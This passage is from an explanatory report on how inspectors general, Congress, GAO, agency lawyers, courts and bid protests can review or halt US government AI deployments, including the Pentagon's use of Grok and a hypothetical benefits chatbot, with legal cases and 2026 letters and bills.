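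The reviews also don't appear to have started with an overruled objection. Congress required the Justice Department audit, and the Pentagon's inspector general chose to evaluate the AI office. A worried employee may have prompted one of the other reviews, but confidentiality would keep the public from knowing.

The closest example of a review that took up a complaint and stopped something involves ordinary software. In August 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists that later became part of the AI office. In January 2023, someone told the inspector general's hotline that the team's officials were granting themselves waivers to use unauthorized tools. The auditors added the allegation to their work, and *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (DoD OIG, 2024) confirmed it.

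Two former directors had signed waivers of the department's cybersecurity rules themselves, although the team's charter allowed them only to request waivers from the officials responsible for those rules. The team's lawyer explained that the first director had set a precedent and the next had followed it.

One former director had also authorized a messaging app that the department did not allow for sensitive information, with messages set to delete automatically. A later director withdrew that authorization in November 2022 on the inspector general's recommendation. The withdrawal ended the approved use of the app, but it came two months before the hotline complaint, so the complaint did not cause it.

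The complaint led to a finding after 16 months, and the team was still using unauthorized tools when the auditors published it. Managers agreed with 14 of the audit's 15 recommendations but gave no plan for carrying out seven of them.

The auditors could prove misconduct because the directors lacked the authority to waive the rules. Hegseth's barrier-removal team has that authority, except over statutory requirements. If it waived the same cybersecurity policies for an AI system today, an inspector general could still criticize the risk but would probably find it harder to show that anyone had broken a rule.

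## Congress and the Government Accountability Office

Unlike an inspector general, Congress can force an agency to switch off an AI system, but only by passing a law. Members of Congress asked many questions about military AI in 2026, but the public has seen almost no answers.

An objector can approach Congress without her agency's permission. A 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give Congress information, although classified material needs more care. A sympathetic member's options then depend largely on whether their party holds a majority.

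### Congressional tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | Who can use it | Must the agency respond? | Can it halt a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | No | No |
| Request for a GAO or IG review | Any member, but committee leaders get priority | It owes the reviewer records, but can reject the recommendations | No |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | No | No |
| Hearing | Committee chair, so the majority | Officials usually attend | No |
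| Subpoena | Committee chair or a committee majority | Yes, but enforcement is slow | No |
| Reporting mandate | Both houses and the president | Yes | Only if the law ties deployment or money to the report |
| Ban on spending | Both houses and the president | Yes | Yes |

The minority party can use the first three tools. A 1928 law also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an agency. It is unclear whether they can enforce the demand, because in 2023 the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court ruling that had let House members sue.

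A hold is a senator's refusal to let a nomination pass quickly. The senator can offer to lift it in exchange for a concession from the agency, but the agency may refuse. In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for about ten months over the Pentagon's abortion travel policy, then relented without getting the policy changed. In 2025, the Senate began confirming many lower-level nominees in a single vote, which further weakens holds.

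Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena on their own. Senate committees usually need a vote or the senior minority member's agreement. If an official refuses to comply, the full chamber can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the same president as the official, decides whether to prosecute. A committee can sue instead, but this can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

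A reporting mandate, such as the duty to tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09, has the force of law. Congress can strengthen a mandate by withholding money until the agency complies. In the 2026 defense authorization act, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied unedited video of its strikes on boats.

Congress has used a spending ban against a data system before. In 2002, the Pentagon was developing Total Information Awareness, a program to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. In February 2003, Congress demanded a report within 90 days and restricted any use of the program against Americans. Congress cut off the program's funding that September, and the office running it closed. Some of the research continued at intelligence agencies after the ban.

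### The 2026 letters on military AI

Senator Warren sent Hegseth ten questions in a March 15 letter, with a deadline of March 30. She requested the xAI agreement, the department's communications with Musk and his company, and details of any testing of Grok. She also asked whether the department had required fixes in response to the warnings from the NSA, GSA and Matthew Johnson.

The question about fixes is probably the most useful, because a full answer could establish whether the officials who approved Grok had read the warnings. That would show whether they overruled the objections or nobody passed the objections on to them. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

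On July 6, Warren (2026) wrote again, this time about the agreements with eight AI companies. She asked for the full contracts by July 20 and asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models for the same task. That comparison is the central issue with Grok, since most of the warnings were that it was worse than its rivals.

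Warren complained in a July letter that the department had ignored earlier requests for contract details. She was referring to a March 23 letter about Anthropic, so her complaint doesn't show whether the department answered the questions she had sent on March 15. The Pentagon may have replied privately. No answer to the July letter seems to be public either.

Warner (2026) and five other Democratic senators instead wrote on March 25 to the heads of AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, asking nine questions and requesting answers by April 3. They accepted that adopting commercial AI quickly was a legitimate aim, but said Hegseth's strategy disregarded legal oversight and testing.

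Writing to the companies has some advantages, since they know what they sold and can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. The senators also asked whether engineers with security clearances could report misuse to bosses who lacked clearances, and whether any contract stopped the company from telling Congress. The answer to the second question would matter to an xAI engineer who noticed that Grok was giving analysts false reports. But a company has no duty to answer a letter, and it may not want to upset a customer that had just labeled Anthropic a security risk. No replies appear to be public.

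In their October letter to President Trump, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked for a briefing by November 11 on the White House's own use of chatbots, including its record-keeping, according to FedScoop. They cited reports that Trump had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They also asked about past incidents and mentioned a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. They did not claim to know that a chatbot had caused the strike, but wrote that Americans had a right to know if one had. There is no public sign that the White House gave the briefing.

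None of these letters visibly slowed the government's adoption of Grok. By late October, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and OPM were using it to varying degrees, and the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a higher government security authorization.

A letter can still be useful later because it records when an agency head was warned, and a committee that gains subpoena power can reuse its questions.

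### The IRS and facial recognition

Letters helped change one government technology within days. In November 2021, the IRS announced that taxpayers would soon need an account with ID.me, a private company that verifies identities, to use many of its online services. To open one, most people had to take a video selfie, which facial recognition software compared with their identity document. In January 2022, the company admitted that it also checked selfies against a larger database of faces, after previously denying that it did so.

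Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee sent the IRS a list of questions on February 3. On February 7, Ron Wyden, the committee's Democratic chair, asked the agency to reverse its decision, and several House Democrats also wrote to it. The IRS announced the same day that it would move away from the technology. Two weeks later, it said that taxpayers could prove their identity in a live video interview instead.

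The remedy was narrower than the announcement suggested. ID.me kept its role at the IRS, and taxpayers could still choose to verify their identity with a selfie. But they no longer had to submit to facial recognition to see their own tax records, and that requirement had been the main complaint.

The senators' letters probably weren't the only cause. Newspapers had covered the plan heavily, privacy groups were campaigning against it, and the Treasury was reportedly already looking for alternatives. Tax season was also starting, so the IRS risked angering millions of taxpayers, and it had a substitute it could introduce quickly. No IRS employee is publicly known to have objected to the plan beforehand, so this was not a case of an overruled objection.

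The IRS heard from both parties, including the chair of the committee that oversees it, about a system that ordinary people had to use, whereas the Pentagon heard from members of the minority about Grok, a system that the public can't see. The benefits chatbot is closer to the IRS case. Its testers would do well to look for a senator in each party, preferably on the committee that oversees their agency, and to explain how many applicants in each senator's state the chatbot will answer.

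### Do hearings change what agencies do?

One success story is weak evidence of how often oversight works. The best evidence comes from legal scholar Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), which tracked whether documented failings at federal agencies recurred. Failings that committees had examined in hearings were roughly a fifth less likely to recur than similar ones that had received no hearing.

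If half of such failings normally recur, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 40 percent. That is a worthwhile effect for a few hours of testimony, and larger than the many people who see hearings as mostly theater might expect.

The study wasn't an experiment, because committees choose which failings to hold hearings on. They may prefer scandals that an agency is already under pressure to fix, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. They may also pick the most stubborn problems, which would make hearings look less effective. Feinstein compared similar failings to reduce this bias, but he could not observe everything that attracts a committee's interest.

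His result also concerns whether agencies repeat their mistakes. After a hearing, an agency that has launched one bad chatbot might be more careful with the next but keep the first one running. The finding also offers little help to the senators who wrote about Grok in 2026, because they were in the minority and couldn't schedule hearings.

### GAO's study of responsible AI at the Pentagon

A short passage in a Senate committee's report on the 2025 defense bill prompted GAO to study how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. GAO published the results on October 14, 2026, after 25 months of work. The study was the fullest outside look at the Pentagon's AI safeguards that year.

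GAO surveyed ten parts of the military, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and *agentic AI*, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One official answered for each project.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, but three did not know.

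The answers about risk are easy to misread. Every military system carries some risk, and testers are supposed to find it, so the six offices that found risks may have been doing their jobs well. The four that found none may have had simple projects or may not have looked hard enough.

The answers about requirements are more worrying, because contractors build to requirements and testers check against them. If a tenet never becomes a requirement, a system can pass every test without meeting that tenet. But NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some projects were at an early stage, so officials may have added requirements since.

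GAO also looked at staffing and coordination for responsible AI. In 2023, the Pentagon authorized ten posts for this work, including an ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026, the month Johnson's departure became known. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. A council that coordinates the work across the military did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with other AI work. Four components said meetings could have helped with problems they had during that period.

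Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two survey comments relevant to Grok. A Marine Corps official said the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that suppliers of proprietary models did not disclose enough about their data and algorithms. If both problems are widespread, staff who wanted to check Grok on a classified network would have lacked both the department's tools and enough information about the model.

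### What ten answers can show

Ten projects are a small part of the total. Officials had counted 378 AI uses across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. A 2022 GAO report had found that the Pentagon's inventory left out classified projects.

GAO warned that its sample of ten projects could not support conclusions about the whole department. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. It did not pick them at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

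Even a small survey can show that a problem exists. If three officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their systems, at least three projects had a gap that the tenets were meant to prevent. Officials had little reason to invent this answer, since it reflects badly on them. Their favorable answers deserve more caution because GAO asked them to assess their own projects.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued his AI strategy and before the agreement to put Grok on classified networks, so it can't show whether faster deployment has weakened safeguards. Repeating the survey in 2027 with the same ten projects would give a rough answer.

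### A memo instead of a rule

The tenets come from a memo that the deputy secretary of defense signed in May 2021. They cover governance, users' trust in a system, the system's life from design to retirement, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, told NPR that the tenets were only a memo and "not a department instruction". Officials understood that they should follow the tenets, but the Pentagon had not issued them in the form it uses for binding internal policy.

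This weakens an objector's position. A tester who shows that a project ignored the tenets has shown poor practice, but an agency lawyer could reasonably say she hasn't shown that it broke any rule. The leadership can also change the tenets easily. In his strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing policy into line with the strategy's directives, and GAO describes the strategy as redefining responsible AI to favor models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military use. The AI office also lost some standing in August 2025, when the department moved it from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering.

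GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by October 22. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. Some of those date from December 2023, when GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

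These recommendations are sensible, and a council that met regularly might have considered Johnson's memos more seriously. But the recommendations would not reopen any decision to deploy a system. GAO did not recommend pausing any of the ten projects, including the four whose requirements left out the tenets.

### When agencies refuse GAO

The Pentagon answered GAO's survey, but another audit shows how little GAO can learn when agencies do not cooperate. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out which computer systems DOGE staff had accessed at six agencies and whether the agencies had kept those systems secure.

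Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department answered some questions and refused others, citing lawsuits or the sensitivity of the information. GAO established that DOGE teams had access to at least 23 systems at four agencies, but not how much they could see or change. After 18 months, GAO could not tell Congress whether the public's data had been safe.

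The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) would not engage with GAO on DOGE's compliance with security rules. NOAA's general counsel said GAO lacked authority to audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority to conduct the audit and obtain the records. NOAA's objection looks weak. Federal law refers to requests from committees, and a ranking member isn't a committee, but the same law also lets the head of GAO start an evaluation on his or her own initiative.

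NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* describes a similar problem in a separate GAO inquiry into DOGE's staff. Ten agencies supplied nothing, so GAO used public information and court filings to find nearly 150 of the staff. The problem has occurred under administrations of both parties. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the Education Department repeatedly delayed giving GAO information under President Biden, until members of Congress intervened.

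GAO can produce specific findings when it gets records. In an audit of the Treasury, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. The audits used similar methods, so much of the difference in their results is probably due to access to records.

An objector at Veterans Affairs or the Small Business Administration might do better with the inspector general than with GAO. Both agencies ignored GAO's inquiries about DOGE, but in the same period their inspectors general obtained enough records to publish critical reviews of AI. Those reviews concerned chatbots, however, which officials may have found less sensitive than DOGE.

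### GAO's power to sue

GAO can take an agency to court for its records, but the procedure has several steps:

1. **Demand.** The comptroller general, who runs GAO, writes to the agency head and explains why GAO is entitled to the record. The agency head has 20 days to reply.
2. **Report.** If the agency still withholds the record, the comptroller general can report this to the president, the attorney general, OMB, the agency and Congress.
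3. **Lawsuit.** After another 20 days, the comptroller general can ask a federal court in Washington to order the agency to produce it.

GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the head of OMB can also block a lawsuit by certifying that releasing certain internal or law enforcement records would substantially impair the government's work. GAO would therefore struggle to force the release of an NSA review of Grok, but would have a better chance of getting test results for the benefits chatbot.

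GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 to learn whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that the comptroller general had suffered no injury that would entitle him to sue. GAO did not appeal. A 2017 law reaffirmed GAO's right to obtain records and to sue for them, but a judge could still find that a particular lawsuit fails to show the injury the Constitution requires.

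GAO does not appear to have sued over the DOGE audit. It may prefer to negotiate because it needs the same agencies' cooperation on hundreds of other reports, and another loss in court would show all agencies that they can refuse. But agencies that never expect to be sued have less reason to negotiate.

The comptroller general is harder to remove than an inspector general. The term lasts 15 years, and the law allows removal only through impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. But when a term ends, the president chooses the successor with the Senate's consent. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

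### Two Senate bills on military AI

Two bills introduced in June 2026 would replace some of the Pentagon's internal policies with law. One is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). It covers "high-consequence" military AI, including AI that supports lethal targeting, so it would probably apply to Grok's role in Maven.

Under Gillibrand's bill, an under secretary or higher-ranking official would have to confirm in writing that such a system had undergone realistic testing and a legal review, and that the department had documented its known failures. The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment.

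The notice would come early enough for a committee to call officials in before a launch, which none of the 2026 letters achieved. But the duty applies to a category of AI rather than to each model, so if the Pentagon had already notified Congress about AI for targeting, it could perhaps replace Claude with Grok without sending another notice. The notice would also have to summarize the testing, but it might not have to mention that the testers had objected. A simple fix would be to require the Pentagon to attach any written staff objection.

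Gillibrand's proposal would also require AI suppliers to report security incidents, such as the poisoning of a model's data, to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The defense secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. The proposal would bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon could not field most fully autonomous weapons without a law approving the specific system, although defenses against incoming missiles and some other uses would be exempt.

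Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), would require AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 responsible AI plan as they stood on January 1, 2025. Because the date is fixed, the Pentagon could not escape the requirement by rewriting the documents.

Schiff's bill would do more for objectors by letting anyone who develops, tests or uses military AI report safety concerns to oversight officials. It would also require the Pentagon to have procedures for receiving and investigating anonymous complaints, which Hegseth has said he wants to end.

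It also comes closest to forcing a halt. The Pentagon would have to review every AI weapon already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any it could not certify. But the same passage requires a plan for each failed system that includes the justification, "if any", for continuing to use it during repairs. The Pentagon would surely cite that provision to avoid stopping use. The review would not be due until about a year after the bill became law.

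Schiff's bill probably would not apply to Grok. The bill exempts systems that are not weapons from most of its requirements, and the Pentagon could argue that Maven is software for planning strikes rather than a weapon.

Neither bill appears to have left the Armed Services Committee. The defense authorization act is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year. Besides the notification duty for Directive 3000.09, the 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models and to assess its major systems by January 2028. That deadline falls almost two years after Grok was cleared for classified networks.

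### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in early January. Most of the lawmakers who wrote letters about military AI will then be in the majority. Raskin and Garcia are in line to chair their committees, so they could follow their unanswered request for a briefing with a subpoena. Democrats will also set the agenda of the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which Warren sits.

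GAO should benefit too. Requests that used to come from ranking members can come from chairs, so NOAA's general counsel could no longer make her argument. A committee could also subpoena the records that agencies withheld from GAO. The Senate majority can reject nominees, so a nominee to run an agency may find it harder to refuse a pause the way Ed Forst did over the sale of Grok.

Passing laws will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if President Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him. The bills from Gillibrand and Schiff will also expire when the old Congress ends. Democrats will have more leverage over spending, since the government needs new funding every year and neither house has to approve money for a program it dislikes. To use that leverage, they would have to be willing to risk a shutdown over one AI system.

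A committee that wanted to reopen the Grok decision could begin by requesting the security authorization for Grok's use on classified networks. It should show who accepted the risk and what that official knew. The committee could read it in a secure room, which would address the Pentagon's strongest reason for withholding it. If the Pentagon still refused, the committee could sue, but the case might well outlast that two-year Congress.

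## Legal review by agency lawyers and by courts

A judge, unlike an inspector general or auditor, can order an agency to stop using an AI system, sometimes within weeks. An agency lawyer can act earlier by advising that a launch would break the law. But both need a legal violation, and it can be legal for an official to approve a system that failed its safety tests.

### What agency lawyers have to clear

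No general rule requires an agency's general counsel, its chief lawyer, to approve an AI system before launch. The lawyers on the team that plans the purchase usually check whether the agency has the authority and money for the project, whether the contract terms are acceptable, and whether the planned use complies with privacy and discrimination laws. A lawyer who read the benefits chatbot's test report might not find a law that 52 wrong answers out of 400 would violate, because Congress has set no general minimum accuracy for benefits advice.

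A general counsel who finds a violation has more influence than a tester, since few officials want to sign something their lawyer has called illegal. But the agency head can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion, which agencies treat as binding. In February 2025, President Trump barred executive branch employees from advancing a legal position for the United States that contradicts his own or the attorney general's. Officials can also ignore legal warnings, as they did in Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

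The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys or builds technology that handles information about identifiable people. National security systems are exempt. The assessment explains what information the agency will collect, why, and who will see it, and the agency must publish it if practicable. The assessment might reveal that the chatbot stores applicants' medical details without good reason, but it would not show whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

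Outsiders have had trouble enforcing this duty. EPIC, a privacy group, sued over the assessments for a planned citizenship question on the census. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that EPIC could not sue because the missing assessments had not injured its members.

The Pentagon also requires a legal review of every new weapon before acquiring it. The reviewing lawyer asks whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could aim it at a military target. Directive 3000.09 requires two such reviews for autonomous weapons, one before development and one before fielding.

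A weapon can pass legal review even if soldiers could misuse it, because the lawyer mainly checks whether they could use it lawfully. For a targeting aid such as Maven, which may not count as a weapon, the main legal check would come from the military lawyers who advise commanders on particular operations.

### What "any lawful use" leaves out

A supplier's usage policy can prohibit legal uses that the supplier considers unsafe. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for replacing such limits in the Pentagon's AI contracts with permission for "any lawful use". The main limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

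A good democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but not the head of a software company. A military that depends on several suppliers would also find it awkward to follow different prohibitions for each one.

Legal review is limited because the law often gives little guidance on whether a machine is reliable enough for a task, and because the department's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what counts as lawful. Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI on these grounds in a letter to Hegseth. The agreement bars the "intentional" use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, but Warren cited a warning that this wording leaves room for data collection that officials call incidental.

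Safety findings can sometimes serve as legal evidence. Under the law of war, commanders must take feasible precautions to verify their targets, and they are judged on the information they had at the time. A commander who relies on a targeting tool in good faith may have a defense if the tool mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher. That defense is much weaker if testers had already warned her in writing that the tool makes this mistake. An objector should therefore try to get her findings to the lawyers who advise on strikes, as well as to the official who approves the software.

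### The removal of the military's top lawyers

On February 21, 2025, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general, the most senior uniformed lawyers in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He removed Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had recently retired.

Hegseth said he wanted military lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice and not act as "roadblocks". He also complained that a small group of insiders had in effect been choosing their own successors. That complaint is reasonable, since any profession that selects its own leaders can become complacent. But military lawyers are supposed to obstruct illegal orders by advising against them, and a federal statute forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with these lawyers' independent legal advice.

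Five former defense secretaries, including Jim Mattis, who served under Trump, asked Congress to hold hearings on the removals and the firing of other senior officers that night. They questioned whether the administration wanted to remove legal constraints on the president's power.

Hegseth did not link the removals to AI, and their effect on legal advice is hard to measure because such advice is normally confidential. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command had disagreed that the strikes on suspected drug boats were lawful, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer involved had raised concerns. If NBC is right, senior officials can overrule a legal objection much as they can overrule a safety objection.

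### The hurdles to a lawsuit

The chatbot's testers know more about its errors than anyone else, but they probably could not sue to stop its launch because the errors hurt the applicants. A plaintiff needs *standing*, which means showing that the challenged action has caused or will soon cause her a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that doctors could not challenge the approval of an abortion drug simply because they objected to other people's use of it.

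Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a disabled woman that she doesn't qualify, so she doesn't apply and loses six months of payments. She has a concrete injury, but she may still not get the money. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was not eligible for a benefit, and she left without applying. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay what she had lost. Congress later created a remedy for such cases at Social Security, but it covers misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the agency. A chatbot is neither, so a government lawyer could argue that the remedy does not apply.

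Someone with standing must usually also challenge a *final agency action*, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. Agencies can argue that choosing software is a purely internal matter. Federal lawyers did so in Anthropic's suit over its exclusion from government work, saying that agencies dropping Claude were doing "internal IT housekeeping", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument for eight agencies that had ordered an end to Claude's use, because Anthropic had lost them as customers. She accepted that five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had not clearly made a final decision.

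That ruling suggests a pilot would be harder to challenge than a full launch. The housekeeping argument would also be stronger against a member of the public than it was against a supplier that had lost its customers.

Courts can't review some agency decisions. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court would not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program for disabled children, because Congress had left it to the agency to divide its general funding. When a court can review a decision, it normally asks whether the agency followed the law and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether the judge would have launched the chatbot.

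The testers' report could help an applicant at that stage. If the program head never dealt with the 13 percent error rate, the applicant could argue that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", a standard ground for setting a decision aside. The agency might try to keep the report out of court by calling it part of its private deliberations. Test results are mostly facts, so they are probably harder to withhold this way than a memo recommending against launch.

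Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in military cases. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it because the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. People who suspect that Grok affected a decision about them could have an even harder time, since they might be unable to prove that anyone used it in their case.

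Judges also defer to officials on national security. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, despite evidence that sonar could harm whales, largely because it accepted senior officers' judgment about the need for realistic exercises. But courts sometimes reject officials' reasons. An article in Just Security contrasts the deference in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the travel ban case, with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Court found that the official reason for the census citizenship question "seems to have been contrived". It is less clear what judges should do when a national security reason appears contrived.

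### Three cases that people won

In 2011, Idaho began using a new formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who received care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action covering about 4,000 people, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the class members' right to due process. The formula's developers had discarded much of their historical data because of errors and gaps.

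The judge ordered Idaho to improve the formula and the appeals process. In a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a replacement and protect people's budgets in the meantime. The case helps an objector because the formula's quality mattered directly. The chatbot's testers have similar evidence, but the chatbot only gives advice, whereas the Idaho formula set people's benefits.

Arkansas lost a court case over an algorithm that it began using in 2016 to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Nurses had previously used their judgment to set those hours. The algorithm cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 a week to 32. The software also turned out to handle cerebral palsy incorrectly.

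In 2018, an Arkansas judge barred the state from using the algorithm because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it as a rule. He did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate. Because the ruling rested on the lack of notice, the state could have brought back the same algorithm after giving proper notice, but it moved to a different assessment system the following year.

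In Britain, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that scanned faces in public and compared them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020. It found that the police had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which violated his right to privacy. It also found that their data protection assessment was inadequate and that they had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

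Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, because British public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality and the police had not taken reasonable steps to check for bias. This rule would be very useful to safety testers. But the court gave him only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, and it rejected his argument that scanning him had been disproportionate. The police rewrote their policies, commissioned tests and resumed using live facial recognition in 2022.

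### Suits against federal AI

Challenges to federal AI systems are more recent. In October 2025, three unions led by the United Auto Workers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over what they described as AI-assisted monitoring of visa holders' social media. They argued that the program punished people for their views, and reported that members had changed what they posted out of fear. This let the unions claim an injury even if they could not prove the software had flagged a particular member.

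In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration enforcement there. Among other things, they asked the court to stop agents from scanning residents with Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. It is unclear how far either case has progressed, and neither is known to have stopped the use of the technology.

Neither suit depends on showing that the AI makes mistakes. The unions could win even if the software identified every critical post correctly, because they object to the government looking for those posts at all. Testers' evidence of errors could help plaintiffs in such cases, but the errors probably would not be the main issue.

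### Bid protests

A company that loses a competition for an AI contract can sometimes get work on the contract suspended without a court order by filing a *bid protest* with GAO. If the company files quickly enough, usually within 10 days of the award or five days of a required briefing on why it lost, the agency must suspend the work. GAO then has 100 days to decide the protest.

This suspension is the closest thing in federal law to an automatic pause. But the agency can override it with a written finding that it cannot wait because of "urgent and compelling circumstances", or that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. A company can challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO upheld 16 percent of the protests it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2024, but protesters got some relief in about half of cases, often because the agency corrected a problem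 before GAO ruled.

The Court of Federal Claims can also hear protests. In February 2020, one of its judges halted Microsoft's work on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, after Amazon showed that the Pentagon had probably misjudged one technical part of Microsoft's proposal. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. A relatively narrow mistake held up a major military project for well over a year because a rival had the money and motive to challenge it in court.

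Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can file a bid protest, so the chatbot's testers cannot. But their results could help a losing bidder, who would have a good argument if the agency promised to judge products partly on accuracy and then ignored its own tests. The bidder's lawyers could also see much of the evaluation file under a court or GAO order that keeps it confidential.

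Many AI agreements fall outside this system:

- The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic through *other transaction agreements*, which are exempt from most purchasing rules. GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use that kind of agreement.
- An agency may add AI to an existing contract. If the change is within the original contract's scope, there is usually no new award to protest.
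- Each of the eight suppliers on the Pentagon's classified networks has its own agreement, and so has little reason to challenge a competitor's.

Flexible agreements are useful because a protest can add months to a project for reasons unrelated to safety. But they remove one of the few outsiders who could pause a deployment and would have a financial reason to look for flaws in the evaluation.

### Anthropic's lawsuits

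Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began partly as a safety objection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic believed existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" on February 24, 2026, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

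Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

One of the statutes, Section 3252, appears to bar GAO and the courts from reviewing a designation if the Pentagon limits what it discloses about the designation. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. The bar did not stop the California case, in which the government put its whole administrative record on the public docket.

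| | California district court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defense systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Failure to give advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing showed urgency | At most a harmless error, since Anthropic could respond later |
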